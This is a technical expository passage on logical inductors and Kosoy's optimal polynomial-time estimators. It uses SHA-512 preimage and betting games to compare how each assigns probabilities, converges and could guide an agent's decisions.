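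Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. The program lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. It then finds prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Such prices exist only because trades must change continuously with prices. For example, if traders could buy the statement "my price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, they would trade at every price. With continuous strategies, there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

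The prices converge to a consistent probability distribution. For bits about which the theorems imply nothing, this distribution dominates Solomonoff's mixture $M$, but $M$ does not dominate it.

### Where the prices near 1 and 0.9 come from

If a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$, then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price instead kept falling below, say, 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and repeat, gaining at least a cent each time with only a dollar at risk.

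In the SHA-512 game, the statements "the string in round $n$ has a preimage" form such a sequence, so their prices approach 1 by the day of each round, even if checking the statement directly takes $2^n$ steps. This requires no assumption about how hard the hash is to invert. AIXItl fails because it needs proof that the new string is a hash, while a logical inductor can learn from the earlier strings.

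For bets, we need the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. A weighting gives each round a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and a fast program must be able to compute it from the prices so far. A sequence of decidable statements is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every such weighting,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,[\varphi_i\text{ is true}]}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}=p.$$

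The brackets equal 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. By the theorem, $P_n(\varphi_n)$ then tends to $p$. In the betting game, suppose each day's list of theorems includes the strings that earlier rounds revealed. If shares cost 80 cents, a trader could buy one per round and gain 10 cents on average. Since the fraction of winning bets settles at 0.9, the trader could gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss. If the price stayed above 90 cents, a trader could profit by selling.

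For this to hold, the game must meet three conditions. First, no trader can reproduce the tosses in polynomial time. This rules out even a good pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed, because some trader has that seed built in. Second, $s_2$ must stay hidden until after the day's price is set. Third, if traders can learn $s_1$ from the prices of other statements, the hash function must prevent them from using it to predict the bet.

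An inductor can therefore price the bet at 0.9 and still price every particular value of $s_2$ near zero. The mixture in the betting game cannot, because it has to add up the probabilities of the matching strings. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of any fixed number of mutually exclusive statements add up correctly, but the number of possible values of $s_2$ doubles with every round, so a polynomial-time trader cannot buy a share in each of them to profit from a wrong total.

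"The bet pays" and "$s_1$ has a preimage" are also different claims in this game. The second is true in about 96.3% of rounds, because many unrelated strings have a preimage by chance. When $s_2$ does not match, only a search can show whether another input does.

A more general theorem covers frequencies that change in a predictable way. If bets paid 90% of the time in odd rounds and 30% in even rounds, the prices would approach 0.9 for odd rounds and 0.3 for even ones. The theorem also covers some sequences whose overall frequency never settles. In one example, statements come in blocks of length 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single digit decides the truth of each block. The share of true statements keeps rising and falling, but the price still approaches one half if the digits are hard to predict.

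### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy's theory starts from a probability distribution over questions, so it can handle random strings directly. Let $D^k$ be the distribution of inputs of size $k$, and let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$. A polynomial-time estimator $p$ is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival $q$,

$$\mathbf E_{D^k}\big[(p(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbf E_{D^k}\big[(q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

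where $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible. (Other versions of the theory allow larger error terms.) Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, such estimators are well calibrated, so that among inputs with estimates near 0.9, about 90% of the answers are yes. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also differ very little on average.

In the SHA-512 game, every input that $D^k$ produces is a hash, so an estimator that always outputs 1 has no error. Estimating accurately is much easier than proving a claim valid for AIXItl, because an estimator only has to be accurate on average over the strings the game produces.

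For bets, let $x$ be $s_1$ and let $f(x)$ be the chance that the bet pays given $s_1$. This chance is practically 0 if $s_1$ has no preimage, 0.9 if it has one, and about 0.95 if it has two. A predictor with unlimited time could count the preimages and get a mean squared error of about 0.058 on the actual outcomes, compared with 0.09 for always answering 0.9.

If no fast test can distinguish hashes of random inputs from random strings, no fast estimator can do noticeably better than 0.09. The estimator's answers then have nearly the same distribution whether or not the bet pays, so it cannot gain by varying them, and the best constant answer is 0.9. Kosoy proves a similar result for one-way functions. When a yes-or-no property of the input is hard to guess from the output, the optimal estimate is always one half.

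Kosoy also proves that optimal estimators exist whenever a fast program can generate questions together with answers that are correct on average. Both games meet this condition. As in the repair with optimal predictor schemes, the estimator uses whichever short program does best on generated examples. With programs of up to $l$ bits, it needs $l^4$ examples. For $l=20$, this means testing about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples each.

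This theory does not cover the original Benford test. The test has only one statement for each $n$, so rival estimators could receive the answer as one extra bit of data per $n$. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator without such data must still match rivals that have it, so it would have to be almost perfectly accurate on questions of this kind. If no fast program can compute the first digits, no such estimator exists.

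| Method | What goes in | Rivals | When a bet gets a value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford-test algorithm | the number of a statement | programs that select statements within a time limit | no rival selects rounds with a different share of winning bets |
| Logical inductor | a growing list of theorems | polynomial-time traders | no weighting based on past prices finds a different share |
| Optimal estimator | a string from a known distribution | polynomial-time estimators | no fast test distinguishes hashes from random strings |

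### Convergence and running time

None of these guarantees applies to a particular round. A logical inductor remains one if we change all its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. An inductor could therefore misprice the first million bets and still satisfy every theorem above. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives, for every provable statement and margin of error, a day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of 1.

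Some later results on time-limited prediction do give explicit numbers of observations, including those of Hirahara and Nanashima from 2023 and 2025. But their general prediction algorithms require that no one-way functions exist, and these games are difficult because they use hash functions that are hard to invert.

The algorithms are also far too slow to use. For statement number 1,000, the Benford-test algorithm may have to run about a trillion simulations, because it combines every candidate probability with every pair of short programs and every earlier statement. Garrabrant and colleagues call their market algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and searches for prices, which they do not specify.

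### From probabilities to actions

In the betting game, an agent with these probabilities only has to compare 0.9 with 0.5, because its action does not affect the strings. AIXItl could not use a market price this way unless its design were changed, because a price near 1 is not a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer a rule for making decisions. A logical inductor does not select which questions to work on, so it may use most of its computing time on statements irrelevant to the agent's next action.

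An agent also has to consider actions it will not take. If a deterministic program will press 0, then "this program presses 1" is a false mathematical statement, and in logic anything follows from a falsehood. We can still divide the probability of "it presses 1 and earns a dollar" by the probability of "it presses 1". But as both probabilities approach zero, the theorems no longer determine the ratio, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well logical inductors handle such questions.

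Kosoy has a partial answer for conditions that are hard to check. If no fast program can tell that a string is not a hash, then estimates of the form "the reward, given that this string is a hash" are nearly unique on average, even for strings that are not hashes. But an agent's own next action may be much easier to predict. So an agent that always pressed 0 in the SHA-512 game could be almost certain that each string was a hash and still have no reliable estimate of the reward for pressing 1, unless it sometimes pressed 1 at random.
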